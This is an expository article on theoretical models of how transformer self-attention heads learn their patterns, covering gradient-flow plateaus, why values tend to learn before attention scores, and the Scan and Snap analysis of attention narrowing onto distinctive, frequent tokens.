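# Theoretical Models of How Self-Attention Learns Its Patterns

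## What an attention head computes and how it is trained

Self-attention is the part of a transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models, that moves information between positions in a text. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. At every position, a head computes weights over that position and the ones before it, then combines information from those positions in proportion to their weights. The weights are almost even at the start of training, but by the end many heads have a sharp, recognisable pattern. One head may read almost entirely from the previous token, and another from the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. These patterns are not programmed but learned through gradient descent, which adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to improve its predictions. Researchers have tried to explain how this happens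 in a body of theory published mostly since 2023.

### From tokens to an output

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and maps each one to a vector, or list of numbers, called its embedding. $x_j$ denotes the vector at position $j$. In the first layer, this is the embedding. In later layers, it is the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

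A head multiplies these vectors by trained matrices. The position doing the reading gets a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$, and each position it may read from gets a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$, and a value, $v_j = W_V x_j$. The attention score measures how well query and key match:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. The division comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, which suggests that without it long vectors would produce scores so large that the gradients almost vanish. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and these weights are the attention pattern:

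$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

In a language model the sum covers only position $i$ and earlier ones. The head averages the values using these weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$. As Elhage and colleagues pointed out, the four matrices only ever act in two pairs, so the whole head fits in one line:

$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{KQ}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

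The key-query matrix $W_{KQ} = W_Q^\top W_K$ determines which positions the head attends to, and the value-output matrix $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ determines what it passes on from them. Both matrices have rank at most $d_k$, meaning they can use at most $d_k$ independent directions. This is usually far fewer than the number of entries in an embedding, which ranges from hundreds to tens of thousands.

Suppose an attention head reads the text "the lion roars" at the last position. To keep the arithmetic short, let the token embeddings be (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), and ignore the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. Each entry of the key-query matrix is then the score for one query token and one key token. Suppose the row for the query "roars" is (0, 2, 1), and the value-output matrix leaves "the" unchanged, doubles "lion" and flips the sign of "roars".

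| Token read | Score | Exponential of score | Attention weight | Vector passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | (1, 0, 0) |
| lion | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (0, 2, 0) |
| roars | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (0, 0, −1) |

The output is the weighted sum of the last column, (0.090, 1.330, −0.245). If the key-query matrix were all zeros, as it roughly is at the start of training, every weight would be one third and the output would be (0.333, 0.667, −0.333). Multiplying the original key-query matrix by three puts 95 per cent of the attention on "lion". Adding the same number to all three scores doesn't change the weights, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. A pattern therefore sharpens when the key-query matrix grows in a direction that separates the tokens' scores, which is why so much of the theory studies how that matrix changes during training.

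### Gradient flow, saddle points and plateaus

The network's final layer gives every possible next token a probability. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the training text; many theoretical papers use squared error instead. If $\theta$ stands for all the weights, gradient descent repeats the update $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. As $\eta$ shrinks towards zero the jumps merge into a smooth curve, the gradient flow:

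$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L(\theta)$$

Theorists prefer this form because calculus applies to it directly. It leaves out the noise of training on random batches and the adaptive step sizes of optimisers like Adam, which people normally use to train transformers.

The flow stops wherever the gradient is zero. Such a point may be a minimum or a saddle point, where some direction still lowers the loss. Training that passes close to a saddle slows down, and the loss curve shows a plateau.

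Two weights are enough to produce one. Let a model's output be the product $uv$, let the target be a positive number $s$, and let the loss be $\frac{1}{2}(s-uv)^2$. Gradient flow gives

$$\frac{du}{dt} = v\,(s-uv), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = u\,(s-uv)$$

Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other, so when both are tiny, neither changes much, even if the error is large. The point $u=v=0$ is a saddle because the loss falls if the weights leave it with the same sign and rises if they leave with opposite signs.

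Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved these equations as part of a theory of deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices. The quantity $u^2-v^2$ never changes, so weights that start equal stay equal, and their product $p=uv$ follows an S-shaped curve from its starting value $p_0$:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p\,(s-p), \qquad p(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st}}{e^{2st}-1+s/p_0}$$

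With $s=1$ and both weights starting at 0.01, the product takes 2.3 units of time to reach 1 per cent of the target, by which point the loss has fallen by only about 2 per cent. It passes the halfway mark at 4.6, and the climb from 10 to 90 per cent takes 2.2 units. Starting the weights at 0.001 delays the halfway mark to 6.9, but the climb still takes 2.2. The delay grows logarithmically as the initial weights shrink, while the duration of the climb does not depend on them. The delay comes from multiplying the two weights, since a single weight $w$ fitted to the same target can represent the same outputs but moves fastest at the start and has no plateau.

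An attention head contains several such multiplications. Queries multiply keys, the output matrix multiplies the value matrix, and the attention pattern multiplies the output of the value-output matrix. The wait is much longer when more than two factors start small. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved for feedforward networks, which have no attention, that the escape time grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ when two layers start at a small scale $\varepsilon$, and like $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$ when $r \geq 3$ layers do. In the toy problem, the wait would be about 100 units of time with three equal weights starting at 0.01, compared with 4.6 with two.

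Independent products with different targets are learned at different times. From starting weights of 0.01, a product with target 1 is half learned at time 4.6, and one with target 0.25 at about 15.6. When they are trained together, the total loss drops, stalls and drops again. This staged learning needs no change in the data or the learning rate. Saxe and colleagues found that their curves fitted simulated linear networks with small random starting weights reasonably well. The curves also fitted a nonlinear network on the same task, though they thought this agreement was probably specific to the problem. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) showed in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* that larger starting weights shorten the plateaus in linear networks and in attention without the softmax.

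Plateaus also occur in real small transformers. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied shallow transformers on algorithmic tasks and identified the slow learning of attention patterns as a key bottleneck. The patterns improved while performance was still flat, and intervening on attention changed how long the plateau lasted. Likewise, in the toy model, $u$ and $v$ grow tenfold while the loss falls by 2 per cent.

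### Why the full dynamics resist solution

For a real head the gradient is easy to write down. Let $g_i$ be the direction in which a small change in the head's output $h_i$ would lower the loss fastest, and let $\bar{x}_i = \sum_k A_{ik}x_k$ be the average of the vectors the head currently reads. The downhill push on a single score is then

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}} = A_{ij}\; g_i^\top\, W_{OV}\,(x_j - \bar{x}_i)$$

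In words, gradient descent raises a token's score when what the head would pass on from that token is more useful than the current average. This is hard to analyze because everything on the right-hand side changes during training. The softmax ties $A_{ij}$ to all the other scores at that position. The gradient of $W_{OV}$ depends on the attention pattern, $g_i$ depends on the rest of the network, and $x_j$ shifts as the layers below learn. These effects must also be averaged over training sequences that each produce a different pattern. Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention*, attribute the difficulty to the interactions inside the softmax and the coupling between layers. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, call the softmax case intractable in general.

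So theorists simplify, usually in several ways at once.

| Simplification | What it buys | What it may hide |
|---|---|---|
| Merged parametrisation: train the key-query matrix as one free matrix | One multiplication fewer, and fewer saddle points | Plateaus that arise because queries and keys multiply each other; the cap on rank |
| Diagonal weight matrices | Weights that pair up like $u$ and $v$, each pair with a conserved quantity | Directions that rotate and mix during training |
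| No softmax (linear attention) | Access to the solved theory of linear networks | Competition between tokens for a fixed total of attention |
| No position information | The order of the context drops out | Heads that read by position, such as previous-token heads |
| One layer | No other attention layer to track | Patterns that need two layers working together |
| Very long sequences | Token frequencies settle to their probabilities | The effect of short or unusual contexts |
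| Some parameters trained much faster than others | The fast part can be solved with the slow part held still | Feedback between the two |

In *Scan and Snap*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023) use five of these together. Their model has one layer, no position information and an infinitely long input. Its decoder, the part that turns the head's output into a prediction, learns much faster than attention. They also replace the embeddings and weight matrices with two free tables that hold one number for each pair of tokens, much like the scores in the "lion" example. They argue that position information can be left out because transformers still work decently without it. The assumption that the decoder learns faster is harder to take for granted, and *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026) examines what happens when the key and query weights learn faster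 instead.

Experiments directly support removing the softmax, which looks like the most drastic item in the table. In *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)*, Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2023) trained three-layer linear transformers on regression problems with five-dimensional inputs. These models reproduced several known oddities of full transformer training, including the large advantage of Adam over plain stochastic gradient descent. This is better evidence about the shape of the loss than about attention patterns, because Ahn and colleagues warn that linear attention may learn denser scores.

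Merging the key and query matrices into one can change the stages of learning that these theories are meant to explain. When training started from small weights, Zhang, Singh and colleagues found that the loss dropped abruptly once with a merged matrix and several times with separate ones. Ahn and colleagues, however, saw largely similar loss curves either way.

A less obvious drawback of the long-sequence limit is that it can make softmax attention linear in the query. Suppose the context tokens are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, and absorb the scaling into the key-query matrix. The softmax weights each token by an exponential, which shifts the Gaussian's mean but leaves its covariance unchanged. As the context grows, the softmax average for a query $x$ therefore approaches $\Sigma W_{KQ}^\top x$, which is linear in $x$. Goel and colleagues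 build on this result, and *Attention-based PCA* (2026) uses the same limit to extend results from a linear operator to softmax attention. Such theorems are stated for softmax attention, but the limit removes most of the softmax's effect on the average. The limit does not make attention linear in this way when the vocabulary is finite, as in *Scan and Snap*.

Theorists have begun to remove some of these restrictions. Goel and colleagues proved convergence for softmax networks of any depth with all layers training together on finite data, but only for a linear regression task and with a purpose-built optimiser instead of ordinary gradient descent. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) instead simplifies the head further, to a trainable matrix times the softmax of a trainable vector. This isolates the softmax, but the scores no longer come from tokens,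 so the model cannot explain how training produces one key-query matrix that works for many different sequences.

### What attention can represent, where training ends, and the path between

Theorems about attention address different questions, and a result on one is easily mistaken for a result on another. Some concern what attention can represent, such as proofs that a transformer with suitable weights can approximate essentially any function or simulate a Turing machine. Tian and colleagues point out that these results do not establish whether training would find those weights, and that k-nearest neighbours is also a universal approximator, though it is far weaker in practice.

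Other theorems concern where training ends. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) considers one softmax attention layer as the number of heads goes to infinity, and shows under certain regularity conditions that if the gradient flow converges, it converges to a global minimum. The result does not establish how long training takes or describe what any head looks like during training.

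Scan and snap, the work on stages in linear attention, and *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues, 2023) all describe the path that training takes. The last of these derives stepwise growth in rank from pairs like $u$ and $v$. Zhang, Singh and colleagues compared merged and separate versions that reach the same final solution, but the merged version gets there in a single drop in loss and the separate version in many. This difference matters in practice because real training runs stop when the compute budget runs out, and, as Rawal and DeWeese note, the final model lacks whatever has not emerged by then.

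## Why values tend to learn before attention scores

An attention head starts out attending almost evenly to all tokens. Gradient descent can improve this pattern only by using differences in what the tokens would contribute, and a token's contribution is its value. In many models, the values therefore change first and the attention scores follow. The gradient on a single score shows why this happens and when to expect exceptions.

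### The gradient on a score

Take one query position and drop its index. The head averages the values, $\sum_j a_j v_j$, where $a_j$ is the attention weight on token $j$. Let $u$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to this average, and let $b_j = u^\top v_j$. If the weight on token $j$ could rise while the others stayed fixed, the loss would change at the rate $b_j$, so a negative $b_j$ marks a helpful token. The softmax does not let the others stay fixed, however. Raising score $k$ raises $a_k$ at the rate $a_k(1-a_k)$ and lowers every other $a_j$ at the rate $a_j a_k$. Adding up these effects gives the score gradient stated earlier, now in terms of $b$:

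$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = a_k(1-a_k)\,b_k - \sum_{j\neq k} a_j a_k\, b_j = a_k\Big(b_k - \sum_j a_j b_j\Big)$$

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, call the negative of the bracket the "advantage", a reinforcement learning term for how much better an action is than the average under the current policy. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) makes the same connection by proving that the score gradient has the form of a policy-gradient update.

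Suppose there are three tokens with weight 1/3 each, and $b = (-3, 0, 0)$. The weighted mean of $b$ is −1, so the derivatives with respect to the three scores are −2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. Gradient descent raises the first score and lowers the other two. With a learning rate of 1, one step raises the first weight from 0.333 to 0.576.

If $b$ were $(-3,-3,-3)$, every derivative would be zero. The scores get no gradient as long as every value has the same effect on the loss, however large the error is.

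The factor $a_k$ also shrinks the derivative when a token has little weight. Keep $b = (-3,0,0)$ and let the first token have weight $a$. The derivative on its score is then $-3a(1-a)$. At $a = 0.01$ this is about −0.03, which is about 22 times smaller in magnitude than at $a = 1/3$, even though the token would be just as useful. A head that gives a token very little weight is therefore slow to increase it. The derivative is equally small at $a = 0.99$, so an attention pattern that is almost fully formed also changes slowly.

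### Why small weights delay the scores

The gradient on a value involves no comparison between tokens. It is a sum over all the positions $i$ that read from token $j$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = \sum_i a_{ij}\, u_i$$

Even attention makes the weights in this sum equal, but it doesn't make them zero. Keys and queries are worse off, because the chain rule brings in another factor:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_K} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}}\, W_Q\, x_i x_j^\top$$

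The gradient on $W_K$ contains $W_Q$, and the gradient on $W_Q$ contains $W_K$. If both are zero, neither ever moves.

Counting the small factors in each gradient gives a rough estimate of the delay. Suppose the query, key, value and output matrices all start at a small scale $\varepsilon$. The vector $u$ contains the output matrix, so the gradient on the value matrix has size $\varepsilon$. Each $b_j$ multiplies $u$ by a value, so it has size $\varepsilon^2$. The gradient on the key matrix multiplies $b_j$ by a query, so it has size $\varepsilon^3$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the gradient on the value matrix is about 10,000 times larger than the gradient on the key matrix. Merging keys and queries into one free matrix removes one factor of $\varepsilon$, but the score gradient still stays small until the values grow.

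Li, Li and Risteski (2023) argued this intuitively in *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* and looked for the delay in practice. They trained a four-layer transformer on Wikipedia text, starting all the matrices near zero and updating them together. For roughly the first 100 steps, the value matrices grew while the key and query matrices stayed close to zero. Over the next 300 steps, the key and query matrices started growing significantly. They also warn that the two stages are not usually visible with common default settings.

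Chen and Luo (2025), in *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, made the counting precise for a one-layer transformer with a feed-forward layer, trained on binary classification. They expanded the loss in powers of $\varepsilon$. The value matrix and the two feed-forward matrices appear at order $\varepsilon^3$, multiplied by a plain average of the input, while the keys and queries first appear at order $\varepsilon^5$. So to leading order, the keys and queries do not change while the product of the other three matrices grows until the approximation breaks down. Chen and Luo proved that this breakdown happens in finite time with probability one. A two-layer model that they trained on the WikiText language data, without layer normalisation, showed the same sequence.

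### How scores and values reinforce each other

Agarwal and colleagues describe how the score and value updates reinforce each other once the values differ. If token $j$ has a helpful value for query $i$, the score $s_{ij}$ rises. The larger weight gives query $i$ a larger share in the gradient on $v_j$, so $v_j$ moves further in the direction that helps the query, and the score rises again. When one query accounts for nearly all the attention on a token, a step on the token's value lowers that query's loss by an amount proportional to $a_{ij}^2\lVert u_i\rVert^2$. Agarwal and colleagues compare the process to expectation–maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between assigning data points to clusters and moving the cluster centres, with the attention weights corresponding to the assignments and the values to the centres. They offer this as an interpretation and do not derive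 an objective that both procedures optimise.

The experiments use a single head with no residual connection or layer normalisation. In a small simulation with five positions and random targets, attention concentrated on a few positions per query over about 100 steps. The main experiment is a prediction task on sequences of 2,000 symbols, drawn from an alphabet of eight, in which each symbol repeats with probability 0.3. One set of runs used a learning rate of 0.01 for everything, and the other raised the rate for the value matrix to 0.1. After 1,000 steps, the average loss over five seeds was 2.058 with equal rates and 1.970 with the higher value rate. The runs with the higher value rate took 430 steps on average to reach the final loss of the equal-rate runs.

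This is weak evidence about the natural order of learning, because the experimenters set the difference in speed themselves. They also did not try a higher learning rate for keys and queries, which might have sped up training too. Neither group came close to the theoretical minimum loss of about 1.829. Guessing evenly among eight symbols gives a loss of $\ln 8 \approx 2.079$, and the equal-rate runs had covered less than a tenth of the distance from there to the minimum, while the others had covered less than half.

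Agarwal and colleagues justify the higher learning rate by saying that value gradients are typically smaller than attention gradients early in training. The count for small weights gives the opposite order, so their claim can hold only when the weights start larger.

They also report that attention often settles early while the values keep changing. This concerns the end of training, so it is consistent with the values learning first. When $b_j$ is the same for every token that still has weight, the score gradients vanish, but $u$ need not be zero, so the values can keep changing. In their companion experiments on small inference tasks, the predicted probabilities kept improving after the attention maps had stopped visibly changing.

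### Word knowledge in translation models

The idea that values are learned first is older than most of the theory of transformer training. In *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) studied LSTMs with a single attention head added. LSTMs are recurrent networks that read a text one word at a time. They proposed that a translation model first learns which input words go with which output words, and then learns to attend to the input words it can already translate.

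One analysis of the early phase replaces attention with a plain average. In this model, an input word starts to become associated with an output word at a rate set by how often the two occur together, compared with the input word's average over all output words. IBM Model 1, a word-alignment method from 1993, starts from the same counts.

Snell and colleagues then trained full models with attention held uniform throughout. For each output word, they measured the probability the model would give it when reading from each input position alone. The position that a normally trained model attends to most ranked in the top 5 per cent on this measure in 29 to 36 per cent of cases on the translation datasets and 18 to 65 per cent on the classification datasets. The chance level was 5 to 8 per cent. So a model that never learned to attend can predict a good part of the eventual attention pattern,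 but it also misses much of it.

Yao, Hang and Xu (2026), in *Context Staircase*, found a similar order in token embeddings trained from small initial weights. The embeddings first reflect which answers a token goes with regardless of context, and only later its combinations with other tokens. When a model learned addition, for example, the number embeddings first lined up in order and later separated into odd and even.

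### The argument and its hard cases

"Values first, attention second" rests on four premises:

1. Attention stays nearly even while the key and query weights are small.
2. Even attention is enough for the values of different tokens to become different.
3. These differences give the scores a useful gradient.
4. The key and query weights can turn that gradient into a pattern that works across many sequences.

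Counting the small factors supports the claim that attention stays even, but only for small starting weights. Giving keys and queries a higher learning rate than the readout, or decoder, would shorten the delay. By the same count, their rate would have to be about $1/\varepsilon^2$ times higher to cancel the delay. That factor is 10,000 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ but only about 11 for $\varepsilon = 0.3$, so with larger starting weights a moderate change in learning rates could reverse the order. If the readout is exactly zero, $u$ is also zero, and no learning rate will move the scores until the readout changes.

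The count of small factors is an argument about gradient size, so an optimiser that ignores gradient size is a harder test of it. *On the Optimization and Generalization of Two-layer Transformers with Sign Gradient Descent* (2024) studies such an optimiser, which uses only the sign of each gradient. Values still moved first, while keys and queries stayed at their initial level. But in this phase the values learned mostly noise in the training examples, not the useful word knowledge that the argument depends on.

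Whether values can become different under even attention depends on the data. With even attention, a query pushes the values of all the tokens it reads in the same direction. The values separate only because different tokens occur in different sequences, with different answers. Snell and colleagues removed this difference by training a model to copy random orderings of the same 40 words, so that every input word occurred equally often with every output word. Over 20 random seeds, the model sometimes failed to learn the task, but it succeeded every time when each sequence used 40 words drawn from a vocabulary of 60.

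In some tasks, a model may have to learn the right attention pattern before it can learn useful values. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports an experiment in which a plain transformer learning a linear map made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. Biasing the attention scores toward the correct pattern let training converge in under 1,000. The rest of the network could evidently learn quickly once attention was right.

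Attention scores can learn when the values are random and fixed, but they mostly learn a different pattern than in normal training. Random values make the numbers $b_j$ differ by chance, so the scores get a gradient immediately. Snell and colleagues tried this on six classification datasets, freezing every parameter outside the attention layer at its random initial value. Even at its best, the resulting attention agreed with that of a normally trained model in only 8 to 19 per cent of cases.

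Frozen embeddings are less of a problem. Li, Li and Risteski fixed each token's embedding to a one-hot vector and still saw the two stages, because the value matrix could still learn. The argument requires something trainable between the token and the loss, but it doesn't matter much whether that is the embedding or the value matrix.

The last premise can fail even when the earlier ones hold. Snell and colleagues trained a model to rearrange 40 input words by one fixed, arbitrary permutation. Word knowledge is as easy to acquire in this task as in ordinary copying with the same vocabulary. The model learned to copy perfectly within 300 steps but never learned the permutation. They attribute this failure to LSTMs' built-in tendency to attend to the input in order, so the result may not carry over to transformers.

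### Which delays are derived and which are assumed

In a theoretical model, values can learn before attention scores either because the equations produce that order or because the theorist imposed it. *Scan and Snap*, by Tian and colleagues, imposes it by assuming that the decoder learns faster than the attention scores. Other theories derive the scores' initial lag and assume that it continues.

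Chen and Luo derive the slow start of keys and queries. For the next stage they assume that the value and feed-forward matrices have almost stopped changing while the keys and queries are still small. Under that assumption the attention weights follow

$$\frac{dW_Q}{dt} = F\,W_K, \qquad \frac{dW_K}{dt} = F^\top W_Q$$

where $F$ is a fixed matrix computed from the data and the settled weights. Each matrix drives the other, as in the two-weight toy problem, so both grow exponentially from their small starting size. Chen and Luo checked the assumption on synthetic data. After the first stage, the directions of the value and feed-forward matrices barely changed, and the attention weights were still near their starting size. This makes the assumption reasonable for that model, but nothing in the theory guarantees such a clean handover, and a head's values and pattern can also develop together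 within one stage.

In their theorems, Li, Li and Risteski impose the two stages by holding attention uniform in the first and the values fixed in the second. Joint training in their experiments led to similar solutions, but they had no clear explanation for why the value matrix stops growing. On their synthetic data, training only the values gave a loss only slightly higher than training everything, so learning attention added little.

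Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, derive a delay in learning attention scores without very small weights and with the same step size for all trained parameters. Their model classifies texts as positive or negative. Token embeddings serve as both keys and values, a single trained vector serves as the query, and the readout is fixed. After one gradient step of size $\eta$, the embedding of each token $s$ has moved along the readout direction by $\eta\alpha_s/2$, where $\alpha_s$ is the number of times the token occurs in positive texts minus the number in negative ones, divided by the total number of tokens. The query vector has changed only by an error term, which shrinks as the embedding dimension grows. The bound on this error is loose. It is smaller than the largest possible embedding shift only when the dimension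 exceeds about 234,000. After this first step, Wu and colleagues freeze the embeddings and train only the query vector, so the training procedure imposes the rest of the order.

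## Scan and snap: how attention narrows onto distinctive tokens

Once a decoder has learned which context tokens go with which next tokens, the attention scores receive a useful gradient. In *Scan and Snap*, Tian and colleagues showed that in a one-layer model, this gradient shifts attention away from tokens that occur with many different next tokens and toward tokens that occur with only one, especially the frequent ones. The shift then slows so sharply that the attention pattern looks frozen.

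### The model and its data

The model reads a series of context tokens followed by a query token, and predicts the token after that. Its head attends to the context tokens but not to the query token itself. For a vocabulary of $M$ tokens, the parameters are two $M \times M$ tables:

- $Z$ is the attention table. Entry $z_{ml}$ is the attention score that query token $m$ gives to context token $l$.
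- $Y$ is the decoder table. Entry $y_{ln}$ is the amount by which reading token $l$ raises the output for next token $n$, before the final softmax.

In an ordinary transformer, with the embeddings as the rows of a matrix $U$, these tables would be products of trained matrices, with $Z = U W_Q W_K^\top U^\top/\sqrt{d}$ and $Y = U W_V^\top U^\top$. Tian and colleagues instead train the tables directly, starting from zero. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (2024) lists several other theories that merge the key and query matrices. Tian and colleagues' tables also include the embeddings, so nothing the model learns about "ship" carries over to "boat". The tables would be impractical for a real vocabulary, since with the 50,272 tokens of the language model OPT-175B, each would have about 2.5 billion entries.

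The training data consist of $K$ sequence classes, one for each possible next token. Each class $n$ has a fixed query token and a probability $P(l|n)$ for each context token $l$. Suppose the possible next tokens are "sea" and "stage", and the query token is always "the", so the model must use the context to predict which comes next. The context might contain "ship", "wave" and "on" when the next token is "sea", and "actor", "curtain" and "on" when it is "stage". "Ship" is a distinct token because it occurs with only one next token, while "on" is a common token because it occurs with both.

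In an infinitely long sequence, each token makes up exactly its expected share of the context. The total attention on all copies of token $l$ in class $n$ is then

$$c_{nl} = \frac{P(l|n)\,e^{z_{ml}}}{\sum_{l'} P(l'|n)\,e^{z_{ml'}}}$$

Even when all scores are equal, a frequent token gets more attention in total because it fills more positions. Tian and colleagues rescale these weights into a vector $f_n$ of length 1 to approximate the normalisation layers of real transformers. The decoder makes its prediction from this vector.

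### Why distinct tokens gain score and a common token loses it

Because the decoder learns much faster than attention, Tian and colleagues solve for the decoder first and hold attention still. The decoder learns to link each mixture $f_n$ to its next token. Mixtures that share a token interfere with each other, and the attention scores move so as to reduce the overlap. For a distinct token $l$ of class $n$, the score follows

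$$\frac{dz_{ml}}{dt} = \eta_Z\, \xi_n\, f_{nl}^2$$

and if there is exactly one common token, its score follows

$$\frac{dz_{ml}}{dt} = -\eta_Z \sum_n \xi_n\,(1-f_{nl}^2)$$

where the sum covers the classes with query token $m$. Here $\eta_Z$ is the learning rate of the attention table. The positive number $\xi_n$ grows with the overlap between class $n$ and the other classes, and shrinks as the decoder's errors disappear. Every distinct token's score therefore rises, and the common token's score falls. Tian and colleagues call this the discriminative bias.

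One factor in the square $f_{nl}^2$ is the attention weight that scales every score gradient. The other comes from the decoder, which learns stronger links for tokens that make up more of the mixture. So a token that already has more attention is also more useful to attend to.

The scores for one query always add up to zero, so the common token's score falls by exactly as much as the distinct tokens' scores rise in total.

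### How frequent tokens crowd out rarer ones

A token whose score rises can still lose attention if other scores rise faster. For two distinct tokens of the same class, $l$ and $l'$, the first equation implies that the ratio of their scores' growth rates is the square of their attention ratio. If one token has twice the attention of the other, its score rises four times as fast, and its lead grows.

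Tian and colleagues measure the lead by the relative gain $r = (c_{nl}/c_{nl'})^2 - 1$ and prove that

$$r(t) = r(0)\, e^{2\left(z_{ml}(t) - z_{ml}(0)\right)}$$

Suppose the tokens occur with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. All scores start at zero, so the attention ratio starts at 2 and $r(0) = 2^2 - 1 = 3$. When the more frequent token's score has risen by 1, $r = 3e^2 \approx 22.2$, and the attention ratio is $\sqrt{23.2} \approx 4.8$. With probabilities 0.2 and 0.18, the same rise raises the ratio only from about 1.11 to 1.65.

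| Rise in the more frequent token's score | Rise in the rarer token's score (0.2 and 0.1) | Attention ratio (0.2 and 0.1) | Rise in the rarer token's score (0.2 and 0.18) | Attention ratio (0.2 and 0.18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 3.03 | 0.36 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 4.81 | 0.60 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 12.84 | 0.79 | 3.72 |

The rarer token's score approaches a ceiling. However long training lasts, it can rise by at most 0.144 in the first pair and 0.83 in the second. Tokens therefore lose attention in order, starting with the rarest and ending with those nearly as frequent as the most frequent token. This is the "scan" in the title, and Tian and colleagues call the preference for frequent tokens the frequency bias. In their model the bias does little harm, because any distinct token identifies the next token with certainty, so the bias only affects which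 of several equally reliable clues gets the attention.

Small differences in the starting scores can reverse the order. In the pair with probabilities 0.2 and 0.18, the rarer token wins if its score starts more than 0.105 above the other's. With 0.2 and 0.1, its score would have to start more than 0.69 above. Tian and colleagues suggest this is one benefit of having several heads, since heads with different random starting scores can settle on different combinations of tokens.

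### Why the narrowing slows down

If $\xi_n$ stayed large, the most frequent distinct token would soon take all the attention. It does not, because the decoder eventually predicts well and leaves little error to correct. Let $x$ be the lead of the correct next token over any other in the decoder's output before the softmax, and let $p$ be the probability the model gives to the correct token. The factor in $\xi_n$ that depends on the decoder is then approximately $x(1-p)$. It is small at first because the decoder has learned nothing, and small again at the end because the decoder makes few errors. The lead itself obeys

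$$e^{x} + (M-1)\,x = \frac{M\,\eta_Y\, t}{K} + 1$$

where $\eta_Y$ is the decoder's learning rate and $t$ counts training steps on single sequences. At first $x$ grows in proportion to $t$, and later only like $\ln t$.

Tian and colleagues place the start of the slow regime at roughly $2K \ln M/\eta_Y$ steps. For their simulated values of $K = 10$ and $M = 1000$, the formula gives 276 steps when $\eta_Y = 0.5$. A correction that they absorb into the approximation raises this to about 365. According to the equation for $x$, the model gives the correct token a probability of 12 per cent after 100 steps, 50 per cent after 158 and 84 per cent after 276. The snap thus happens as the decoder learns the task, and doesn't require a change in the learning rate.

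To find out how far the attention scores get, Tian and colleagues add up the push over time. They define $B(t)$ as $\eta_Z$ times the integral of $\xi_n$, and show that the leading token's score can rise by at most $B(t)$. Apart from an additive constant,

$$B(t) \approx \frac{1}{4}\ln\!\Big(C_0 + 2K\,\frac{\eta_Z}{\eta_Y}\,x(t)^2\Big)$$

where $C_0$ is a small constant. The growth factor $e^{2(z_{ml}(t)-z_{ml}(0))}$ in the relative-gain law can therefore increase about linearly with time before the snap, but only logarithmically afterwards. With both learning rates at 0.5, the bound lets the leading score rise by about 1.1 between steps 10 and 100. After step 276, a further rise of 1 would take more than $10^{25}$ steps.

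In an abstract on the NeurIPS conference site, Tian and colleagues wrote that the narrowing "stops" at this transition. In the full paper they used "decelerates", which fits the theorem better because $B(t)$ has no upper limit, so attention would still narrow to a single token in infinite time.

This part of the theory rests on rougher approximations than the relative-gain law. The formula for $B(t)$ applies when all classes share one query token and the single common token has little attention left. It also treats the factors that rescale each mixture to length 1 as constant, although they change as attention narrows. Tian and colleagues present their estimate as qualitative, and they prove their theorem from the simplified equations without deriving those equations from the model.

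The simplification also loses a factor of $K$. The scores add up to zero, so when $K$ similar classes share one query, the common token's score must fall by about $K$ times what the distinct tokens of any single class gain. The simplified equations make the two amounts equal. With the factor restored, growth still switches from fast to slow, but the distinct tokens' scores rise roughly $K$ times less.

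### How the two learning rates set the final sparsity

Since $B(t)$ contains the ratio $\eta_Z/\eta_Y$, a higher decoder learning rate $\eta_Y$ makes the snap happen earlier and leaves attention more spread out. A higher attention learning rate $\eta_Z$ makes the pattern sparser. Raising both rates by the same factor leaves $B$ at the transition unchanged, but the transition comes earlier, so attention is sparser after the same number of steps.

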